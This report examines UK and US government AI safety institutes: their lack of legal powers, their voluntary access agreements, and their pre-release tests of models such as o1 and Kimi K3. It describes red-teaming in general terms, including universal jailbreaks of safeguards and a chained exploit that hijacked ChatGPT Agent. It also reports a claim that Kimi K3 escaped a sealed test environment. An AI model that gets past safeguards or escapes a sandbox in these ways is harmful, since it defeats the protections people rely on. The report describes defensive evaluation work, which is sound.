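# Government AI safety institutes as convenors and funders of external evaluators

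## How can a government body without legal powers steer AI developers?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, or help others test them, but have no legal power over the companies that build them. The United Kingdom set one up in November 2023, and the United States announced another the same month. The British institute is now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026, and "CAISI" here refers to the institute under all three names.

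Both bodies rely on voluntary cooperation. They test the models that developers choose to show them, fund research, work with independent testers and publish guidance. AISI also gives away testing software. Political scientists call this way of governing orchestration and have studied it for some time, mostly in international organisations.

### Testing a model before its release

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. *Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering out dangerous answers.

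Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks, and someone asks whether it could help an unskilled person break into computer systems. A team of testers builds a practice network with deliberate weaknesses and tells the model to break in. They record how many of the weaknesses it finds and how far it gets without human help, then give last year's model the same tasks for comparison. To test the safeguards, they pose as criminals, ask for help with an attack in many different ways, and list every phrasing that gets past the model's refusals. The developer now has a measure of the danger and a list of gaps in the safeguards, with time to fix some of them before release.

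The testers could be the developer's own staff, but a company with a launch date has an obvious interest in reassuring results. They could also come from a government institute or be *external evaluators*, meaning nonprofit, company or university teams that belong to neither the developer nor the government. Government testers and external evaluators both need *pre-deployment access*, which is the developer's permission to test a model before its release.

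ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, draws a comparison with the US road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the results and sets national standards. An AI institute may run tests that are just as careful, but it sets no binding standards and cannot obtain an unreleased model the way anyone can obtain a car.

### The British and American institutes

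The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which makes it part of a ministry rather than a regulator with its own statute. It was founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the government renamed it in February 2025. It aims to give governments a scientific picture of what advanced AI might do, so it evaluates risks to national security and public safety, researches safeguards and shares its findings with allied governments. According to DSIT's annual report and accounts for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026), AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, has access agreements with the major frontier developers and employs over 100 technical staff.

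The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial online wiki entry, dates the institute's initial budget of $10 million to March 2024 and its change of name from US AI Safety Institute to CAISI to June 2025. The latest name came with a wider change of vocabulary. President Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) had the new term in its title by 30 September 2026.

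NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's current remit. CAISI is the government's main contact for companies that want commercial AI systems tested. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards, compares American systems with those of adversaries, and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors. Abroad, it represents the United States in opposing foreign rules that it considers burdensome to American technology. This duty fits poorly with its testing role, because the same small office examines American developers and argues their case overseas. CAISI remains part of NIST, although Reuters'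 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House.

CAISI has a much smaller budget than AISI. The Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Official British figures are consistent with that ratio. DSIT's research budget includes £240 million for AISI over the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. That is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is close to the exchange rate of recent years.

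Counting borrowed money narrows the funding gap between CAISI and AISI. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million for the year. According to the article, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Using AISI's four-year average, the funding ratio is a little over five.

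### What they cannot require

Neither institute can require a developer to hand over an unreleased model, allow enough time to test it properly, or provide a version without safeguards so that testers can measure its underlying capabilities. They also cannot make a developer explain how it trained a model, fix a weakness, postpone a release or publish a finding, and they cannot fine a developer that refuses. They have no more authority over external evaluators, so a nonprofit can turn down an institute's money and ignore its guidance.

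Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on goodwill for its access to models, and that only legislation could change that. CAISI's position is even weaker. According to Transformer, no official or company is legally required to heed it, and no statute sets out its responsibilities, so an administration can drop them. In June 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, a quarter of AISI's.

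Other parts of the US government do have legal power over developers. In 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have run its own tests only days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that they influenced the decision.

Similar institutes exist in ten other countries, France and Japan among them, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Britain often helped to set them up.

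### Orchestration

A government body without legal powers has more in common with a United Nations agency than with a regulator. It has a large task, some expertise and a little money, but the organisations whose conduct it wants to change do not answer to it. *Orchestrating global governance* (2015), the closing chapter of a book by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl, says their project began with the puzzle of how international organisations can have any effect when they lack the authority and resources that governing seems to need.

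A body without legal powers can steer others through what *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) calls orchestration. The *orchestrator* wants to change how a *target* behaves but cannot, or would rather not, command it. It therefore offers support to an *intermediary*, a third party that already shares its goal and is free to refuse. The intermediary then tries to influence the target, also without giving orders.

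*Orchestrating Global Solution Networks* (Abbott and Hale, 2014) gives the example of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which spent several years urging companies to publish reports on their social and environmental record, with limited progress. UNEP then joined two American nonprofits in founding a separate organisation, the Global Reporting Initiative, which wrote a reporting standard and promoted it to business. UNEP helped with administration in the early years and publicly endorsed the organisation. By 2014 more than 1,800 companies were using the standard.

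AISI can take UNEP's role in this chain, with an external evaluator in the middle and a developer at the end. For example, AISI might pay a university team to work out how to test whether a model deceives its users. The team would run the test on several models, show the developers the results and press them to act. The developers might then change their models, even though AISI had told them nothing.

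Support of this kind makes the intermediary more capable. It also gives the orchestrator modest influence over the intermediary, because the orchestrator can attach conditions to its support or withdraw it. Abbott and colleagues distinguish material support, such as money, from "ideational" support, such as guidance and public approval. Neither kind lets the orchestrator compel an intermediary that has lost interest to keep cooperating.

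The theory distinguishes orchestration from other ways of governing by whether the governor deals with the target directly or through someone else, and whether it has hard control or must rely on persuasion and inducements. *Orchestration* (2015), the opening chapter of the same book, sets out the four combinations. The right-hand column below applies them to frontier AI.

| Mode | Route to the target | Control | What it would look like for frontier AI |
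|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation ("hierarchy") | Direct | Hard | A law obliges developers to submit each model for testing and to wait for approval |
| Collaboration | Direct | Soft | An institute tests a model because the developer has agreed |
| Delegation | Through an agent | Hard | A government hires a company to run specified tests, checks its work and can dismiss it |
| Orchestration | Through an intermediary | Soft | An institute gives money, software or recognition to evaluators who already want to test models |

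In the regulator–intermediary–target model, as in orchestration, a body influences its targets through intermediaries, but here that body makes rules. A financial regulator, for example, relies on auditors to check whether companies have followed its accounting requirements. AISI and CAISI have no binding rules, so "orchestrator" describes them better than "regulator".

Delegation and orchestration both often involve a public body paying a private one, but they go wrong in different ways. A government that delegates can pick whoever is most able, because a contract, some monitoring and the threat of dismissal will mostly keep even an unwilling agent at work. The usual problem is that the agent slacks. Abbott and colleagues cite private water suppliers that neglected their pipes despite their contracts, until many towns took the service back. An orchestrator cannot threaten dismissal, so it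 must choose partners who share its goals, even if they are less able. In post-war Kosovo, foreign donors backed multi-ethnic groups that believed in reconciliation and, for that reason, had little standing on any side of the conflict. For an institute, the equivalent would be an evaluator that sincerely worries about dangerous models but lacks the engineers or computing power to test one.

An institute can also lose influence over an evaluator by helping it succeed. European governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions in the 1990s. Two decades later, many of the largest broke with those governments and lobbied for supervision at the European level. An evaluator that grew with an institute's grants might likewise become well enough known to make its own arrangements with developers and stop listening to the institute.

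A government often accepts such a loose arrangement because it has no better one. To delegate, a governor needs authority that it can grant and take back, and usually the consent of anyone who could block the move. Orchestration requires much less of both. It also costs less, because a willing collaborator needs less pay and less monitoring than an agent. And some tasks go better when the governor keeps its distance. Abbott and colleagues note that states will accept international nuclear inspectors only if they do not see the inspectors as another state's tool. Similarly, a report that a model is dangerous may carry more weight if it comes from a team that neither a government nor a rival developer controls.

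A contract that looks like delegation on paper also becomes orchestration in practice when few third parties can do the job, because the threat to replace one of them isn't credible. Governments rarely cancel weapons contracts, even when the weapons are late and expensive. If only a handful of teams can test a frontier model properly, an institute that hires one of them is presumably in a similar position.

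Weak bodies have stretched narrow mandates in this way before. In 2009 one scholar described the secretariat of the UN climate convention as living in a straitjacket because governments supervised it so closely. *The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change Secretariat as an orchestrator* (Hickmann, Widerberg and colleagues, 2019) traces how the secretariat later enlisted cities, companies and campaign groups, publicised their work on emissions, and used their example to press governments to do more. The study draws on documents and 17 interviews with secretariat staff and experts close to them, so it is better evidence of what the secretariat did than of whether any government did more as a result.

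### Five techniques and how the institutes use them

The literature describes a fairly stable set of techniques: convening, agenda-setting, assistance, endorsement and coordination. The institutes use all of them, but some much more than others.

Convening means bringing the right people together when nobody else could. Ken Livingstone, as mayor of London, invited representatives of 18 large cities to discuss their emissions, and the C40 network of cities grew out of the meeting. The American institute gathered a consortium that had more than 280 member organisations by December 2024, according to the EA Crux Project. The consortium gives the institute a list of contacts and gives evaluators a way to meet one another, though a large membership does not in itself change what any developer does.

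An institute sets the agenda when it influences which questions evaluators ask and how. According to NIST, CAISI is inviting public comment until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the difference a model makes to what a person can accomplish. An uplift study might measure, for example, how much further a novice gets with a dangerous laboratory procedure when a model helps. Nobody has to follow the guide, but a team designing such a study must decide who takes part, what the comparison group may use and what counts as success. Adopting a standards agency's published method for these decisions is easy, and ignoring it would be awkward.

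Assistance is the most tangible technique. AISI awards research grants, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint centre on testing and evaluating AI. AISI also wrote Inspect, a free framework for building and running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

Endorsement has been important elsewhere. The United Nations hosted the launch of the Global Reporting Initiative at its General Assembly, which lent the new organisation some of the UN's standing. The institutes have done less to endorse organisations formally. CAISI's remit does provide for agreements with evaluators as well as developers, and such an agreement would show developers that the government takes the evaluator seriously. Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further, proposing that AISI help define what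 a trustworthy testing firm must be able to do and that the UK's accreditation service then certify the firms that meet the requirements.

Coordination keeps several bodies from duplicating or contradicting one another's work. CAISI is responsible for developing evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The Inspect framework also helps, because teams that build their tests in it can rerun each other's work.

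Abbott and Hale looked at 223 international networks for solving public problems and found that 53 of them were at least partly the product of orchestration. Six organisations were involved in 42 of the 53, and the US and UK governments were two of the six, so both know the method well. The count is evidence that orchestration is common, but much weaker evidence that it usually works, because it covers networks that came into being and would mostly miss failed attempts.

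In 2009 Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change created a body to award a seal of approval to good carbon offset schemes, which sell consumers a reduction in emissions elsewhere to balance their own. The department worried that some schemes were of poor quality. The body closed in 2011, having failed to shift the market towards its standards. Abbott and Hale give three reasons for the failure. The department's criteria excluded some leading private standards, and many sellers thought their own criteria stricter. People in the market doubted that the department's staff understood the subject. And sellers already looked to industry associations for guidance.

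The parallel with AI testing is fairly close. An institute that wants developers and evaluators to adopt its methods must know at least as much as they do, and they must see it as the natural place to turn. On this view, AISI's hundred or so technical staff, some of whom held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are its main source of influence as well as the people who run its tests. According to Transformer, CAISI also has strong technical staff, but far fewer.

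### Where the theory fits badly

Abbott and colleagues built their theory on cases from banking, health, climate policy and foreign affairs, and AI institutes depart from it in several ways, most obviously by doing much of the work themselves. When AISI tests a model under an agreement with its developer, there is no intermediary, so this is collaboration in the terms of the table above. The same is true when CAISI tests models under the agreements it signed in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. An institute's own testing and its support for outside evaluators reinforce each other, since staff who test models every week are more credible when they advise evaluators on method. But the two roles may also conflict, because a developer has limited time for outside testers before a launch, and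 an institute could end up competing for that time with the evaluators it supports.

Money plays a larger part than orchestration theory suggests. Abbott and Hale found that financial support was a minor factor in most of the cases they studied, because most orchestrators had little to give. They also don't count contracts for services as orchestration, and see them as closer to an employer's relationship with a hired agent. AISI has £240 million over four years, and the institutes use contracts and conditional grants alongside guidance and persuasion. Much of the institutes' work therefore lies between orchestration and delegation, which Abbott and colleagues regard as the ends of a continuum.

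The institutes also belong to states, which can legislate, whereas UNEP could never have threatened companies with a law on environmental reporting. A developer that turns AISI away has to consider that Parliament might respond with a statute, so developers may comply with an institute's requests even though it cannot compel them. Abbott and colleagues expect governments to insist on hard control when they think a goal is especially important, and to settle for orchestration when they care less. The American export controls on Mythos and Fable fit that expectation, and suggest that governments may sideline an institute when its subject matters most.

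The hardest case for the theory is an evaluator that needs something from the developer it evaluates. Orchestrators usually seek out intermediaries with a reach they lack. UNEP, for example, backed a network of investors because companies listened to investors more than to UNEP. In AI testing, the institute often has better access than the evaluators it supports. AISI tells potential recruits that it has priority access to top models, while an external evaluator may have to ask each developer for permission, model by model. Abbott and Hale warn that targets must not dominate an intermediary, because it could then no longer do its independent work. A grant can pay an evaluator's engineers, and Inspect can save them a lot of programming, but neither provides an unreleased model. A developer that dislikes a report can deny the team that wrote it access to the next model before release, and the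 institute that funded the team cannot force the developer to restore that access.

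## How do the institutes get to test models before release?

An institute gets an unreleased model by asking the developer for it. Usually the institute first signs a general agreement with the developer, then gets access to particular models as they near release. The fullest public record of such a test is for OpenAI's o1, which AISI and CAISI both examined before its release on 5 December 2024.

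### One test from start to finish

On 29 August 2024 CAISI announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for CAISI to receive the company's major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The two institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, as UK AISI announced at the time.

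OpenAI then gave both institutes an early version of o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, say in their joint technical report only that they had "a limited period of access". This version lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, which was a problem for the testers because a model that garbles its commands will fail a hacking task even if it knows a lot about hacking.

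Staff first ran the tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might hide what the model could do. They adjusted the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks, reduced the faults further, and ran the full set again. The findings come from that second full run.

In many of the tests, o1 worked as an *agent*, taking a series of actions instead of answering one question. The institutes' software sent it a task description, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and included the result in the next message. This continued until the model finished the task or reached the step limit.

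For its hacking test, CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had assembled from professional competitions. Each challenge involves exploiting a weakness in a piece of software to recover a hidden string of text. CAISI gave o1 ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The model solved 45% of the challenges at least once, compared with 35% for the best of several earlier models. Across all attempts, the figures were 35% and 30%. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were. NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, notes that o1 solved every challenge the earlier models had solved, plus three in cryptography.

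AISI ran 47 challenges of its own choosing. Of these, 32 were unpublished, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. At the "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79% and the best earlier model solved 90%. At the next level up, "cybersecurity apprentice", the technical report gives o1's score as 46%, equal to the best earlier model's, but NIST's summary gives it as 36%.

The other tests covered biology and software. On CAISI's multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, o1 did about as well as earlier models. It did better when CAISI gave it bioinformatics tools. AISI chose not to publish its biology findings. CAISI also tested AI development by having o1 improve other machine-learning models. On a scale where 100% is the most improvement humans had achieved, o1 averaged 48%, against 49% for the best earlier model. On AISI's software engineering tasks, o1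 scored 50%, clearly behind the best earlier model's 67%. Apart from cryptography, o1 was no more capable on these tests than models already on the market.

Both institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1. They made no recommendation about whether to go ahead, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release. They also thought the results might understate its abilities, because they had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, and users would have much longer to learn how to use the model well.

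The institutes' findings on o1 became public on 18 December, 13 days after the model's public release. OpenAI acknowledged the institutes' tests in its own safety report on o1 but left out the results.

### How many days the testers get

The number of days is public for some later models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects the figures that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Most of these figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its work.

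UK AISI had eight days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, starting on 13 November 2025. CAISI had a week, including at least two or three days of *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers. Anthropic launched the model on 24 November, and two days later AISI published an account of its tests of a pre-release version. For the next model, Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, CAISI again had a week, but AISI had only three working days.

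Those periods are short by the standards others have proposed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Among recent models in miclchen's list, the longest documented access was to OpenAI's GPT-5, which the nonprofit evaluator METR received four weeks before release. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2026 provides for up to 30 days of access, also voluntary, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Many developers disclose no figure, so the known cases may not be typical.

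Three working days are probably enough to run existing automated tests. They leave little time for the repairs and repeat runs that the o1 test needed, and even less for designing a new experiment when a result looks odd. Apollo Research, another external evaluator, had early access to Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

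Even a developer that gave testers generous access would face a trade-off, because companies keep changing a model until shortly before launch. Testers who receive an early version have more time, but their findings may not hold for the model that the public gets. Findings from the final version do apply, but they arrive only days before launch.

### Which version they get

To measure a model's underlying capabilities, testers need a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses every request scores zero regardless of its abilities. They also need a version with the safeguards switched on, and ideally information about how those safeguards work, to test whether a criminal could get help from the model in practice.

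According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, it looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that defeat the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" models, which had certain guardrails removed, and unreleased prototypes of the safeguards. OpenAI also shared its internal policy on biological misuse, let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests, and switched off individual protections so that AISI could attack the others separately.

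An outsider with an ordinary account could have done very little of this. OpenAI's engineers had to build some of the access specially. A developer that provided only a login would get a much weaker test, but could still say that the government had examined its model.

### The American agreements

CAISI now has agreements with five developers. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST announced at the same time that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs".

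NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This figure is hard to interpret because the agreements cover tests both before and after release, and NIST does not say how many were of each kind, which models were tested or how much work counts as one evaluation.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can work with information they could not show a company. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes of national security specialists from several agencies.

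The texts of the agreements are not public, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the administration did not disclose the details of the 2026 versions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how early a developer must provide a model, whether CAISI may publish its findings, or how much notice either side must give before withdrawing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original memoranda as not legally binding, and nothing published since suggests that the new versions are different.

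On 11 May, Reuters found that the announcement, published six days earlier, was gone from the Commerce Department's website. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked the commerce secretary to justify the removal, in a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). In early December, the announcement was still missing from NIST's list of CAISI news, which includes items from shortly before and after it. The report that the page was deleted is therefore correct, but there is no public explanation for the removal and no sign that the agreements lapsed.

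CAISI's findings have also become harder to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. The pause cannot have been complete, because CAISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July. But every item about a particular model on CAISI's 2026 news list concerns a Chinese one. AISI, by contrast, published evaluations that year of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

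### The British memoranda

Britain is more open about its agreements, but the published texts contain little about testing. DSIT has released three memoranda with developers, each mostly about other subjects, such as public services, scientific research or data centres.

The earliest memorandum, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), commits the two sides to continuing Anthropic's research with AISI on capabilities and security risks, but doesn't mention access to models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer still. Under it, cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

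Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) deals with access directly. Under it, Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not specify which models the company must provide, how long before release it must provide them, or whether safeguards will be in place.

AISI and Google DeepMind signed a separate research memorandum on the same day, and its text is not public. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, say it covers joint publications and shared access to proprietary models, data and ideas. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* gives a similar but shorter account. By then the company had been letting AISI test its most capable models for two years, so testing did not depend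 on either document.

| Agreement | What is public | Access to models | Legal status and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with OpenAI and with Anthropic, August 2024 | Announcement | Major new models, before and after release | Not binding, according to Jackson; length unpublished |
| The same, renegotiated by May 2026 | Brief official statements | Testing before and after release | Unpublished |
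| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Announcement | Testing before and after release | Unpublished |
| DSIT with Anthropic, February 2025 | Full text | None specified | Voluntary, not binding; no end date |
| DSIT with OpenAI, July 2025 | Full text | None specified | Voluntary, not binding; no end date |
| DSIT with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full text | "Priority technical access" for AISI | Voluntary, not binding; 36 months |
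| AISI with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Descriptions by both sides | Shared access for research | Unpublished |

None of the three full texts has a clause about ending the arrangement early. They hardly need one, since either side can stop cooperating without breaking a legal obligation. The 36 months in the Google DeepMind memorandum are best read as how long both sides hope to continue. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Nothing in Anthropic's published memorandum prevented this.

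All three memoranda allow separate binding agreements. A developer handing over an unreleased model would presumably want enforceable promises about secrecy and security, so such contracts may well exist. If they do, they probably bind the institute more than the developer.

The institutes' findings often stay private too. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. The published evaluations are therefore only a selection, and outsiders cannot judge how representative they are.

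### Testing without permission: Kimi K3

An institute needs no agreement to test a model whose developer publishes its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model for as long as they like. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 23 July.

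The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is told where a weakness is and has to turn it into a working attack, passing a series of milestones on the way. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts Kimi K3's score at 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, the ability to run any code on the target machine, which the most capable models reached in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

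The institutes also tested Kimi K3 in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network has no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to well-guarded ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

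The assessment was narrower than the institutes' usual work. They tested a hosted copy of Kimi K3, and the hosting setup limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI said it planned to run its fuller set of tests once the weights were released. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

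No developer could have delayed this test or withheld a future model in response to it, but the findings came after people had started using the model. If o1 had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have postponed its launch or strengthened its safeguards. Once a company has published a model's weights, though, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can try to remove its safeguards.

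The Kimi K3 test also relied on cooperation from other developers. To compare Kimi K3 fairly with the American models, the institutes used non-public versions of those models with some safeguards disabled. Without that access, they could still have tested Kimi K3, but they would have known much less about how far it was behind the American models.

### Do external evaluators share the institutes' access?

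Public evidence suggests that the institutes get pre-deployment access for themselves and other parts of government. Their own staff ran the o1 tests. The outside specialists who helped CAISI came from the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Homeland Security and the two security agencies mentioned above. NIST's 2026 announcement mentions only evaluators "from across government". The unpublished agreements might allow an institute to bring in a nonprofit or a company, but there is no documented case of either institute doing so.

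External evaluators also test unreleased models, often in the same weeks as the institutes, but they get them from the developers. For example, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5, and Isaac and Larter write that Google DeepMind works with Apollo Research and two security companies, Vaultis and Dreadnode. An evaluator without such an arrangement gains nothing directly from an institute's agreement and has to wait for the release.

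A university team can influence how a government tests a model that the team itself may not have access to. The institutes used Cybench, which came from Stanford, and ExploitBench, which came from Carnegie Mellon. With an open-weight model, the team can also run the tests itself. In August 2026 an outside researcher reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the open internet. Khanna cited this finding in his letter alongside the institutes' own.

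## Do the tests change what developers do?

A developer that receives an institute's findings may fix a particular flaw, strengthen its safeguards more broadly, or delay or restrict a release. Others, such as a government department or a company with a network to defend, may also act on the findings. There are public accounts of fixes, stronger safeguards and action by defenders, but none of an institute's finding leading a developer to delay or restrict a release.

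### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with both institutes on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the most specific case of a fix. It involved ChatGPT Agent, a product released in July 2025 that can use a computer and visit websites on a person's behalf. CAISI staff used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release. They found two previously unknown security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where that person had logged in.

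CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. The team later got past those protections by combining the flaws, which were conventional software flaws, with a weakness specific to AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

OpenAI's account is unusually informative about who found the flaws, how serious they were and how quickly the company responded. It is also more believable because it is slightly embarrassing for OpenAI, since people were already using the product. But the case provides little evidence about whether tests before release change anything, because CAISI attacked the product after its launch. The fix also did not require OpenAI to give up anything it wanted, and a company has strong reasons to repair a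 serious flaw that affects its customers, whoever reports it.

### Stronger safeguards

From May 2025, AISI staff used the special access described earlier to attack the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. The two teams met about once a week, and the work continued through both products' launches that summer.

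AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to extra training for its classifiers, the models that sort harmful material from harmless. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to each kind of change, or whether any led to no change.

OpenAI also relays AISI's view that the safeguards were "substantially strengthened" over the period. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have needed sophisticated techniques and would have triggered many alerts, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the account. That would be a real obstacle for a criminal, although OpenAI does not compare how long an attack took before and after the changes.

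Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes attacked several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found various ways to get harmful requests through, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some weaknesses directly and used other findings to improve detection more generally.

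One attack that an institute found had a larger effect. Anthropic says the discovery prompted it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks, when it could have blocked only that one. This probably took more work than any other change that either company credits to the institutes. Anthropic does not say which institute found the attack, when, how long the redesign took or how much better the new safeguards performed.

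Figures from AISI also suggest that safeguards are improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other to jailbreak for certain kinds of harmful request. AISI's feedback may have contributed to the difference, but so may the developers' own research, and comparing two models cannot separate their effects. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

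### What the official record counts

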